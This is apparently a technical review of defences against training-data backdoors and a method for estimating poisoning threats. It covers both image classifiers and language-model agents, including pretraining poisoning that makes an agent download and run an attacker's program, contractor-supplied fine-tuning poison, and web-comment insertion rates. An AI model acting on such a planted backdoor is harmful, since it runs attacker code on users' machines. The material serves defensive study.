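Denoised Product-of-Experts, a defence for text, takes a different route. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, train a full language model together with a shallow one made from its first few layers. With $p$ for the main model's class probabilities and $b$ for the shallow model's, the combined prediction is

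$$\operatorname{softmax}(\ln p + \beta \ln b)$$

where $\beta$ sets the shallow model's influence. Suppose the shallow model has learned the trigger and gives the target label 99%, while the main model is undecided between two classes. With $\beta=1$, the combined prediction is also 99%. The loss is almost zero, so the main model has little reason to learn the trigger. The defender then discards the shallow model.

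The shallow model doesn't capture every wrong label, so Liu and colleagues added one of four noise-tolerant methods. Across three datasets and four kinds of trigger, adding symmetric cross-entropy to the two-model method improved clean accuracy in 11 of 12 cases but increased ASR in nine. On news topics with rare words as triggers, accuracy rose from 89.8% to 93.6% and ASR from 1.0% to 2.3%. The other methods did better in some cases, but none was consistently best. In this defence, noise tolerance mainly protects clean accuracy, and the shallow model provides most of the protection against the backdoor.

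These tests poisoned 5% to 20% of the data. With only a few poisoned sentences, the shallow model may never learn the trigger, and the main model could then learn it. The method depends on the shallow model being confident about triggered samples while the main model is unsure, so it is a warning sign if both models are confident about nearly the same samples.

### With ten verified samples per class

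A few verified samples give the defender a reference that the attacker hasn't influenced. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Guo, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) uses ten such samples per class in two complementary checks.

1. The network trains for five epochs on the verified samples alone. The average of each class's features becomes that class's prototype.
2. For each suspect image, the method finds the best-matching prototype and trains on the image only if that class agrees with its label. A balancing step prevents the method from assigning every image to one class.
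3. The method also measures how far each image's features are from the verified samples with the same label. The most distant images get negative weights, so the network unlearns their labels.

The label check works on weak triggers because, if the network hasn't learned the trigger yet, a triggered 3 still looks like a 3 to it and doesn't match its label of 7. The distance check works on strong triggers, which give triggered images unusual features. An attacker can weaken a trigger by adding cover samples, which are triggered images with correct labels.

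The table shows the share of poisoned CIFAR-10 images that this method and Anti-Backdoor Learning detected. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, or 150 images, these attacks still had ASRs of 99%, 51% and 70% without a defence.

| Attack | Anti-Backdoor Learning, 5% poisoned | Anti-Backdoor Learning, 0.3% | Prototype-guided, 5% | Prototype-guided, 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch in the corner | 95% | 2% | 99% | 100% |
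| A-Blend, with cover samples | 0% | 0% | 96% | 86% |
| High-frequency pattern, clean-label | 93% | 1% | 93% | 93% |

The prototype-guided method wrongly flagged only 2% to 3% of clean images. Guo and colleagues report an ASR below 2% and clean accuracy above 90% in all of these tests. But verified samples alone aren't enough. An earlier method with the same ten verified samples per class caught 12% of the patched images at the lower rate and wrongly flagged half of the clean ones.

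Cutting the verified samples from ten per class to one raised the share of clean images flagged from 2% to 7% and lowered clean accuracy from 92% to 87%, but the corner-patch attack's ASR stayed at 1%. Falling clean accuracy and a growing number of flagged samples are therefore signs that the reference set is too small. Without the method's balancing step, clean accuracy was 16% and ASR was 99%, so a defender should also check that the assigned classes don't collapse into one.

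Guo and colleagues didn't add honest label noise. The label check should also remove many honest errors, but the distance check may need a new setting because it gives full weight to the 90% of images closest to the verified samples. At 20% noise, at least half of the mislabeled images would therefore get full weight.

The method needs 100 verified samples for a ten-class dataset and 1,000 for a hundred-class one. The samples must also be free of triggers. If ten samples in a set of 1,000 are poisoned, a random draw of 100 would probably include at least one. Checking the labels would expose a dirty-label sample but not a clean-label one, so it is safer to collect the reference samples separately.

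### With a pretrained feature extractor

A defender without verified samples can still use a network pretrained on other images to find labels that look wrong. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* tests this against FLIP, an attack that changes only labels, with 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels changed. It extracts features with DINOv2, a public network that was not trained on the labels being checked.

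The simplest check finds each image's 20 nearest neighbours in the network's features and counts how many have a different label. The study evaluates this check by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen changed label gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

For an attack that makes the network classify dogs as cats, the AUROC was 0.546 with features from a network trained on the poisoned labels and 0.967 with DINOv2 features. It was 0.995 with features from a network of the same design as the first, but trained on clean labels. The poisoned labels therefore caused the low AUROC, not the type of network or the neighbour check. Training on those labels had moved the features of the mislabeled dogs towards those of the cats, so their neighbours no longer revealed the wrong labels.

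The more effective check compares each image with the average features of each class. It first drops the 20% of images furthest from each average, which reduces the influence of wrong labels. The table shows the results of deleting the flagged images and retraining, averaged over three runs. SPECTRE, an earlier defence, looks for unusual groups of samples in the poisoned network's features.

| Attack and defence | Images deleted | ASR | Clean accuracy |
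|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer, none | 0 | 99.7% | 89.5% |
| Truck to deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 (20%) | 1.0% | 90.9% |
| Truck to deer, class averages | 2,981 (6%) | 0.2% | 92.2% |
| Dog to cat, none | 0 | 94.7% | 89.3% |
| Dog to cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 (20%) | 51.3% | 89.1% |
| Dog to cat, class averages | 2,728 (5.5%) | 24.3% | 91.9% |

The remaining ASR on the dog-to-cat attack slightly overstates the damage, because a network trained on clean labels also classifies 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats. Two other attacks on similar classes also kept an ASR of about 24%. Some dogs look enough like cats to pass the neighbour check when relabelled, but the check would catch any truck in the dataset relabelled as a deer.

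Checks like these should also find accidental label errors, but they need most of the neighbours' labels to be correct. If all 20 neighbours of a correctly labelled image truly belong to its class, then with 20% symmetric noise there is a 0.06% chance that more than half of them have a different label. At 40% noise the chance is about 13%, so the check would flag many correctly labelled images.

The neighbour check can fail completely when data is scarce. With five images per class, an image has at most four neighbours with the same label, so at least 16 of its 20 nearest neighbours have a different label and the check flags every image. The defender has to use fewer neighbours or compare class averages instead, although an average of five images is also unreliable.

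These checks detect mismatches between images and labels, so they can't find a clean-label attack. A small trigger probably barely changes DINOv2's features, so the checks should find many dirty-label samples, but the study tests only label changes.

### Why better detection can leave a worse model

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that deleting the most suspicious samples will remove the backdoor. In the dog-to-cat test, three checks used the same DINOv2 features, and each deleted the same number of images before retraining. One of them was Confident Learning, a standard tool for finding label errors.

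| Check | AUROC | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.967 | 53.6% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 67.3% |
| Class averages | 0.951 | 25.7% |

The check with the lowest AUROC produced the safest model. AUROC measures the whole ranking, but the defender deletes only from the top. With 48,500 unchanged labels, an AUROC of 0.96 means that about 1,900 of them rank above a changed label on average, enough to fill most of a budget of 2,728 deletions. A check that ranks a few changed labels very low can have a lower AUROC and still place more of the others near the top.

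Some of the study's other examples are weaker evidence. In one, a variant of the neighbour check ranked labels better but left an ASR of 56.9% instead of 53.6%. Differences this small could be due to chance, since repeated runs with the class-average check had a standard deviation of 2.5 points.

The best check also changes when the attacker knows about it. When an attacker chose label changes to avoid the class-average check, that check found only 1.4% of them, while the neighbour check found 58.5%. Avoiding the check weakened the attack, though, because the labels the attacker had to avoid were often the most useful ones. In retraining tests against such attackers, ASR was between 14% and 24% with a defence and only four to five points higher without one. Catching more changes also brought little further benefit. In one comparison, a check that found 45% of them reduced ASR by only about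 two points more than a check that found 28%.

### With only the suspect dataset

A defender with no verified samples and no suitable pretrained network has to find the poisoned samples by how they affect training. Zhao and Wressnegger do this with HARVEY, which trains a network to perform well on the backdoor and poorly on everything else.

1. HARVEY trains a network for 20 epochs and puts the half of the data with the lowest loss in a suspect group.
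2. It trains a new network on the suspect group and makes it unlearn the rest. It then uses this network to choose a smaller suspect group, and repeats the process for 20 rounds.
3. By the end, the network also recognizes many clean images of the target class. HARVEY uses the network from the first round, which still knows something about the real classes, to return most of these images to the clean group.
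4. A fresh network trains in the usual way on the clean group.

The loss here is a multiple of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the backdoored network gives to a sample's label. HARVEY splits the data at the midpoint of the loss's range, so it treats a sample as suspect when $p$ is above 50%.

HARVEY reduced ASR to below 2% for all six attacks tested on CIFAR-10, most of which poisoned 10% of the data. With the larger of two networks, average clean accuracy was 93.6%, compared with 93.7% without a defence. However, HARVEY also deleted many clean images. Against the small patch, it removed all 5,000 poisoned images but also about 4,000 of the 45,000 clean ones. That loss barely affects accuracy, but losing the same share of a small dataset could matter more.

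HARVEY depends on the first suspect group containing a higher proportion of poisoned samples than the full training set. If the network learns the trigger no earlier than the natural features, the repeated training may reinforce easy clean images instead. The discarded samples would then have many different labels, rather than mostly sharing one as they should in a single-target attack. Anti-Backdoor Learning, which relies on early loss, failed at 0.3% poisoning, which shows how serious this problem can be for such methods.

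Honest errors create the opposite problem because they have a high loss, so HARVEY would put most of them in the clean group and train the final network on them. A noise-tolerant loss in the last step could limit the damage, but these tests didn't include that combination. Neither Zhao and Wressnegger nor Guo and colleagues compared HARVEY with the prototype-guided method. The prototype-guided method has better evidence for cases where a few verified samples are available and the trigger may be weak.

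### Deliberate label noise with a guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that a limited amount of poisoning couldn't have changed a particular prediction. One way to get such a proof is to add more label noise on purpose. RAB, a 2020 method by Weber and colleagues, adds noise to the training inputs instead.

For two classes, the defender makes many copies of the dataset, flips each label in each copy with probability $q$, and trains a model on each copy. The models then vote on each test input. Let $p$ now be the winning class's share of the vote. The random flips partly hide any label an attacker changed, because they sometimes flip it back.

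The proof uses an f-divergence, a type of measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A common example is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the attacker changed $r$ labels, the divergence between the noisy datasets with and without those changes is

$$r\,(1-2q)\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$$

Training can't increase this difference. Moving the vote from $p$ to a tie would require a divergence of at least $\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1}{4p(1-p)}$. The prediction is therefore safe from any $r$ label changes when

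$$r < \frac{\ln\dfrac{1}{4p(1-p)}}{2\,(1-2q)\ln\dfrac{1-q}{q}}$$

More noise covers more changed labels but makes learning harder. For a feature only weakly related to the label, $n$ labels with noise at rate $q$ are about as informative as $(1-2q)^2 n$ clean ones.

| Labels flipped on purpose | Changes covered at a 90% vote | Changes covered at a 99% vote | Clean labels with the same information as 1,000 noisy ones |
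|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 1 | 360 |
| 40% | 6 | 19 | 40 |
| 45% | 25 | 80 | 10 |

With 1,000 labels and 40% flips, the models may disagree too often to reach a 99% vote. Good pretrained features would help, because the models would have less to learn from the labels. The defender also has to estimate the vote from a finite number of models. Even if every model agrees, the defender needs 299 of them to show with 95% confidence that the true share is at least 99%.

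The guarantee is that the prediction would be the same if up to $r$ labels were different, not that the prediction is correct. Honest errors don't count towards $r$, but they can split the vote and so reduce the number of changes covered. The guarantee can cover a dirty-label attack, since the comparison can be with the same triggered images under their correct labels, but it doesn't cover a clean-label attack, where the labels are already correct.

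In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, 75 dirty-label images were enough to plant a backdoor, and all but one of these limits are below that number. The exception, 80 changes, requires a 99% vote from models whose 1,000 noisy labels carry about as much information as ten clean ones. All the limits are far below the 500 to 1,500 changed labels in the FLIP experiments. Huang and colleagues note that certified defences generally protect less well in practice than defences without a proof. The approach best suits a small dataset with strong pretrained features, where training a simple classifier hundreds of times takes little compute and the defender worries about only a few changed labels.

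### What deletion costs a set of 1,000

Deleting 20% of the training set leaves 40,000 images in CIFAR-10 but only 800 in a set of 1,000. The table scales the truck-to-deer results down to 1,000 samples with 30 changed labels. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that detection works as well on a small set. The error row assumes that the part of the error due to limited data is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples.

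| | SPECTRE, 20% deleted | Class averages, 6% deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Samples left | 800 | 940 |
| Clean samples lost | About 171 | 30 to 33 |
| Increase in error from having less data | 12% | 3% |

Filtering can do much more harm to a rare class. If a class has only 20 samples and they look unusual, removing 60 samples across the whole set could delete all of them. Limiting how many samples can be removed from each class prevents this.

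When a dataset contains honest label noise, deleting 6% of the samples may not stop an attack. Suppose the 1,000 samples include 200 honest errors and ten dirty-label poisoned samples, and a check ranks all 210 above every correct label. If the check can't tell the two kinds of error apart, deleting 60 samples removes only about three of the ten poisoned ones, while deleting 200 removes nine or ten. To be sure of removing every poisoned sample, automatic deletion has to discard more samples than there are honest errors, which is a large loss for a small, noisy dataset.

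A small dataset makes manual review practical. At ten seconds per sample, checking 60 flagged samples takes ten minutes and checking 200 takes about 33. The reviewer can correct honest labelling errors instead of discarding those samples, and should remove any sample that contains a suspicious pattern. Clean-label poisoned samples with faint triggers could still pass.

A tester can compare defences on a particular dataset by running each one in full on a copy that has a known trigger and label errors at the expected rate. The retrained model's attack success rate and clean accuracy over several seeds are a better basis for choosing than the number of poisoned samples caught. The test should include a weak trigger with few poisoned samples, because defences that rely on early learning can look excellent against a strong trigger.

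## Estimate the threat to a particular training run

A poisoned sample does harm only if someone can get it into the data, the model learns the backdoor from it, later training leaves the backdoor in place, and the triggered output has consequences. Most backdoor experiments measure only the learning step, because the researchers plant the samples themselves. In a real training run, the other steps can matter more. A backdoor that works 2% of the time could do serious damage in an agent, a language model whose output runs as commands on a computer, while one that always works may threaten nobody in a model that sorts holiday photos.

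### From submitted samples to damage

An estimate starts with six questions about the training run.

1. Who can add or change samples? The list should include anyone who can alter the model that training starts from.
2. How many samples could each of them place, alone or working together?
3. Who assigns the labels or writes the answers?
4. What share of the planted samples would get past filters and human review?
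5. What training follows, and on whose data?
6. What could the triggered behaviour do, and can the attacker get the trigger in front of the finished model?

Questions 2 to 4 give the effective poison count. If an attacker submits $N$ samples, a share $f$ passes the filters and a share $k$ of those ends up with the attacker's label, the count is

$$m = N \times f \times k$$

The tester can compare $m$ with published results or with tests on a copy of the dataset. The rest of the estimate is a chain of probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps succeeded:

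$$\Pr(\text{harm}) = \Pr(\text{attempt}) \times \Pr(\text{learned} \mid m) \times \Pr(\text{survives}) \times \Pr(\text{triggered and acted on})$$

With values of 1%, 90%, 50% and 20%, the product is 0.09%. The chance of an attempt is usually a guess that could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so the product could be too. Comparisons between defences are more reliable. If human approval of risky commands cuts the last factor from 20% to 2%, the threat falls tenfold whatever the chance of an attempt.

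### A crowd-labelled image set with 10% wrong labels

Suppose 200 crowd workers sort 50,000 images into ten classes, with each worker labeling 250 images. They mislabel 10% of the images, and the errors are spread evenly over the other classes, so about 5,000 labels are wrong without any attack. An attacker's chance of success depends on which part of the process they control.

| The attacker controls | The attacker submits | What ends up in the training set |
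|---|---|---|
| Images of other classes | 500 triggered images | About 6 with the target label |
| Images of the target class | 500 triggered images | About 450 with the target label |
| One worker's labels | 250 labels | Up to 250 chosen wrong labels, no triggers |
| Finished image-label pairs | 75 triggered images | 75 with the target label |

An attacker who can only upload images of other classes poses little threat, because the workers would label about 450 of the 500 images correctly.

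Finished pairs are the most dangerous. In the closest experiment, Tsipras and colleagues found that 75 dirty-label images were enough on CIFAR-10, which is the same size as this training set but has accurate labels. That count probably applies here too. Yu and colleagues found that random labels on a quarter of the training set didn't weaken attacks, although they used 5,000 poisoned images. In the logistic model, raising the noise on clean labels from 1% to 10% cuts the break-even count from 92 to 44. No published experiment covered here combines 75 poisoned images with 10% noise, so applying the CIFAR-10 count to this run is still a guess.

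For images of the target class, the closest result comes from the attack by Tsipras and colleagues, which used distorted clean-label images. This result transfers less well, because crowd workers might mislabel distorted images more often. It is unknown how well the attack would work at 10% noise without the distortion.

A single dishonest worker would find it harder to plant a backdoor. In the closest result, FLIP did no better than relabelling random trucks when the attacker knew only 20% of the images, and this worker sees 0.5%. Someone who ran most of the worker accounts would be a much bigger threat.

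Having three workers vote on each label helps a lot. If one worker is dishonest and the other two each make errors 10% of the time, the attacker's label gets a majority only when an honest worker makes the same mistake. This happens 2.2% of the time, so about 5 or 6 of the 250 labels would get through. Voting doesn't protect against finished pairs that skip the labelling step.

A random audit is much less useful here. Checking 500 of the 50,000 images would find about 50 honest errors and, on average, fewer than one of the 75 poisoned images, so the reviewer would reasonably conclude that the crowdworkers were careless.

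### A 1,000-sample fine-tuning set from contractors

Suppose 20 contractors each write 50 requests with answers for a language model. One dishonest contractor would control 5% of the data. Because that contractor writes both the trigger and the answer, there is no separate labelling step to undo the attack.

In the closest test, Souly and colleagues found that 50 to 90 poisoned samples gave an ASR of 80% on GPT-3.5-turbo with a dataset of this size. One contractor's samples would therefore fall at the lower end of that range, and two contractors working together could exceed that range. The test is fairly similar to this run in dataset size and in how the data enter training, but its result applies less well to a newer model, a different learning rate or a more complicated behaviour.

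A careful attacker might need far fewer, since the sets of five or nine samples that Muhamed and colleagues chose reached ASRs of 58% to 80% in datasets of about this size. A smaller count also makes review less effective. Suppose a reviewer reads a random tenth of the set and recognizes a poisoned sample one time in five:

| Poisoned samples | Chance of catching at least one, reading 10% | Chance of catching at least one, reading everything |
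|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | Over 99.9% |
| 9 | 17% | 87% |

Reading every sample is realistic for a set of 1,000. Recording who wrote each one also helps, because reviewers who find one poisoned sample can then check everything else that contractor wrote. A cap on samples per person would make a bulk attack harder, but nine samples would fit under almost any cap.

The recognition rate in this example is invented. Nobody seems to have measured a realistic one, or the chance that a contractor is dishonest. Souly and colleagues note that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of attacks through the public web.

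People other than contractors may also be able to plant a backdoor. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) distinguishes three ways an agent can acquire one: poisoned fine-tuning data, a base model that already has a backdoor, and a poisoned environment. The third applies when a company trains on recordings of agents at work, because someone who controls a website the agents visit could influence the training data without submitting any data themselves.

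### Getting text into a web-scale corpus

Nobody can read a corpus of 100 billion tokens, and much of it comes from pages that strangers can edit. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) provides a basis for estimating an attacker's access to such data. It describes two attacks that guarantee malicious samples a place in a dataset. One exploits datasets published as lists of links, since the content behind a link can change after the list is compiled. The other targets sources such as Wikipedia, which datasets copy at intervals. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues examined how feasible both attacks were on ten datasets, and they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time. Their proposed defences included integrity checks on downloaded files and random or delayed copying, which gives moderators time to reverse bad edits.

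Later work looked at the rest of the web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a public comment would reach a training corpus. They scanned 181,857 pages from a large web archive and found comments on 3.4%. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced comments in stored copies instead of posting any. About 71.9% of the replacements survived the extraction of text, and 5.5% of those were on pages that passed the quality filters of a modern data pipeline. The overall chance is

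$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.13\%$$

At that rate, getting 250 poisoned pages into the corpus would take about 190,000 attempts. This estimate could be too high because it counts pages without comments as failed attempts, and an attacker who avoided them would need far fewer. It could also be too low because a page with comments may not let strangers post, or a moderator may remove what they post.

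The threat also depends on how the poison would reach the corpus and how it is worded. Text in online adverts didn't reach the corpus, because the crawler doesn't capture it. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed poison made of gibberish or repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of poisoned factual claims survived. The well-known result that 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor used gibberish, so it may not apply to a rewritten corpus.

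### What the 92% figure measures

The closest published result for a web-scale corpus comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the Qwen3 design, on 100 billion tokens of web text. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the tokens. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent for command-line tasks. The backdoor was meant to make the agent produce a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program.

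One trigger was a company's name in a file path, which could appear in a user's own request. The other was a rare string that the attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. According to the abstract, the 4-billion-parameter model reached roughly 92% ASR at a 0.1% poisoning rate, and ASR stayed positive down to 0.0005%. The two figures come from different triggers. Both also count a test request as a success if *any of 32* sampled outputs contained the command. The share of single outputs with the command is closer to the ASR in other studies:

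| Model size | Company name, any of 32 | Company name, single output | Rare string, any of 32 | Rare string, single output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues defend the 32-sample measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The measure is reasonable for judging whether an attack could ever work, but the single-output rate is better for estimating how often it would. If agents met the trigger 1,000 times in requests like those in the test, the largest model would produce the command about 509 times when the trigger was the company name and about 18 times when it was the rare string.

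Repeated attempts also help less than the 1.8% rate per output suggests. If every request had that same chance, 32 outputs would include the command 44% of the time rather than 10.5%. Some requests are evidently much more vulnerable than others, so retrying a resistant one may achieve little.

The type of request may explain part of the gap between the triggers. The company-name tests used setup tasks, and the published example mentions a remote setup script, so downloading and running something is a natural response. For the rare string, Hu and colleagues excluded requests to download or install software. Models trained without poison never produced the attacker's command, so the poison caused it. But the controls for the poisoned models didn't include setup tasks with another name in the path, so it is unclear how much of the 50.9% depends on the company name and how much on the type of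 task.

### How many documents would it take?

The table combines results for the 4-billion-parameter model, counted as any of 32 outputs, with the 0.13% inclusion rate for comments.

| Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Company name | Rare string | Attempts needed at 0.13% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.00005% | 0% | – | 190,000 |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | – | 1.4% | 1.9 million |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | – | 0.8% | 38 million |
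| About 500,000 | 0.1% | 92.7% | 10.5% | 380 million |

The 1.4% at the lowest rate comes from one training run and amounts to 14 of 1,000 requests. Only 0.07% of single outputs contained the command. Hu and colleagues tested the more dangerous company-name trigger at this size with 250 documents and with about 500,000, but no number in between, so it could start to work almost anywhere in that range.

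Results from the smaller models don't show whether the count or the share of poisoned documents matters here, because single runs vary too much. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, the 0.6-billion-parameter model reached 0.6% and the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8%, each on a corpus scaled to its size. The larger of the two averaged 4.0% at a 0.1% poisoning rate.

All the runs with 250 documents failed, including those with smaller models. The gibberish attack worked with 250, but running a particular command after several rounds of later training is a harder behaviour to teach. The failed runs also used about an eighth as much poisoned text, because their documents were about 200 tokens long, compared with an average of 1,680 in the gibberish attack.

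The attempts column is even rougher than the ASRs. The simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, probably about a quarter of the length of these documents, and each was part of a longer page about something else. No one has trained an agent on poison in that form. The 0.13% is also a share of pages, not tokens, so adding short comments to that many pages would poison far less than 0.1% of the text.

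For a production model, the estimate depends on extrapolation. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, since ASR rose with model size at a 0.1% poisoning rate. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 0.1% would be about 50 million documents of this length. An attacker would have to place that huge number if only the poisoned share of the corpus matters, but half a million documents, or 0.001% of the corpus, might be enough if the number of poisoned documents matters instead.

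### Does later training remove the backdoor?

In these experiments, clean post-training did little to weaken a strong backdoor. The three stages were fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. For the 4-billion-parameter model and the company-name trigger, ASR over 32 outputs was 30.2% before post-training and 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% after the successive stages. It was low at first because the model hadn't yet learned the format of an agent's conversations. Clean fine-tuning therefore made the backdoor more visible, and a developer who tested only the base model could have underestimated it.

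The rare-string backdoor was less durable. Reinforcement learning reduced its average attack success rate by about a quarter in the largest model and by nearly half in the two smaller ones.

The effects of other poison have faded much more. Graf and colleagues planted text that favoured one company over a competitor and measured the shift in the models' preferences. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the shift, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Larger models lost more of the effect, the opposite of the trend with the agents. In the tests by Souly and colleagues, clean training also slowly weakened a language-switching backdoor.

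These results may be compatible. The preference for a company had no trigger, so it could affect ordinary answers, which clean fine-tuning can correct. Clean data that never contains a trigger should do little to change the model's response to that trigger. But the German backdoor faded without any examples aimed at it, so a backdoor won't necessarily survive just because later data lacks its trigger.

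It seems safest to put survival near 100% for a strong backdoor and to lower that estimate only after testing the actual pipeline. In the contractor case, fine-tuning may be the last step anyway. Training on a web-scale corpus is followed by several more stages, sometimes including extra training on selected high-quality text, a stage that Hu and colleagues didn't test.

### Demonstrations and attacks in use

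Security teams now treat training data and model files as part of the software supply chain. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft account of attacks on coding agents after pretraining, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoning either a dataset or a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model) can let an attacker run code on a victim's machine. That is a reason to take the consequence seriously, but it doesn't show how often anyone attempts such an attack.

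In Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor without using training data, by editing fewer than ten neurons in a finished model. This attack requires write access to the model's weights, so the number of poisoned training examples is irrelevant. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

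But attackers have compromised ordinary software that developers use to build agents. On 17 November 2026, someone published two malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework package, which has about 190,000 downloads a month. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026), these versions collected passwords and access keys, including those for Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. Although this wasn't data poisoning, an attacker could use stolen keys to alter a dataset or model directly, so the first question in the procedure should cover account security as well as contributors.

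So far, checks on the finished model can lower the threat estimate only a little. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) describes a tool that extracts memorized training text from a model and ranks possible triggers. The tool needs the model's files and works best when the trigger produces a fixed output, such as a fixed command. A trigger made of ordinary file paths could be hard to distinguish from other memorized text.

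Microsoft also recommends comparing a model's weights with the original and using AI agents to look for suspicious edits. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam objects that Microsoft gives no detection or false-positive rates for such audits. Comparing weights may also miss backdoors learned from poisoned data. The comparison works because a direct edit makes large changes to a few neurons, while ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights broadly. Poisoned samples change the weights through ordinary training, so those changes would probably look like ordinary fine-tuning. If the poison was in the pretraining corpus, the original model has the backdoor too.

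Restricting what the agent can do works regardless of how the backdoor got there. Microsoft's advice includes minimal permissions, isolated environments for generated code, restricted network access and human approval for high-impact actions. If such controls stopped 99% of harmful commands, the expected number in 1,000 encounters with the company-name trigger would fall from 509 to about five, which would still be too many for an agent with access to critical systems.
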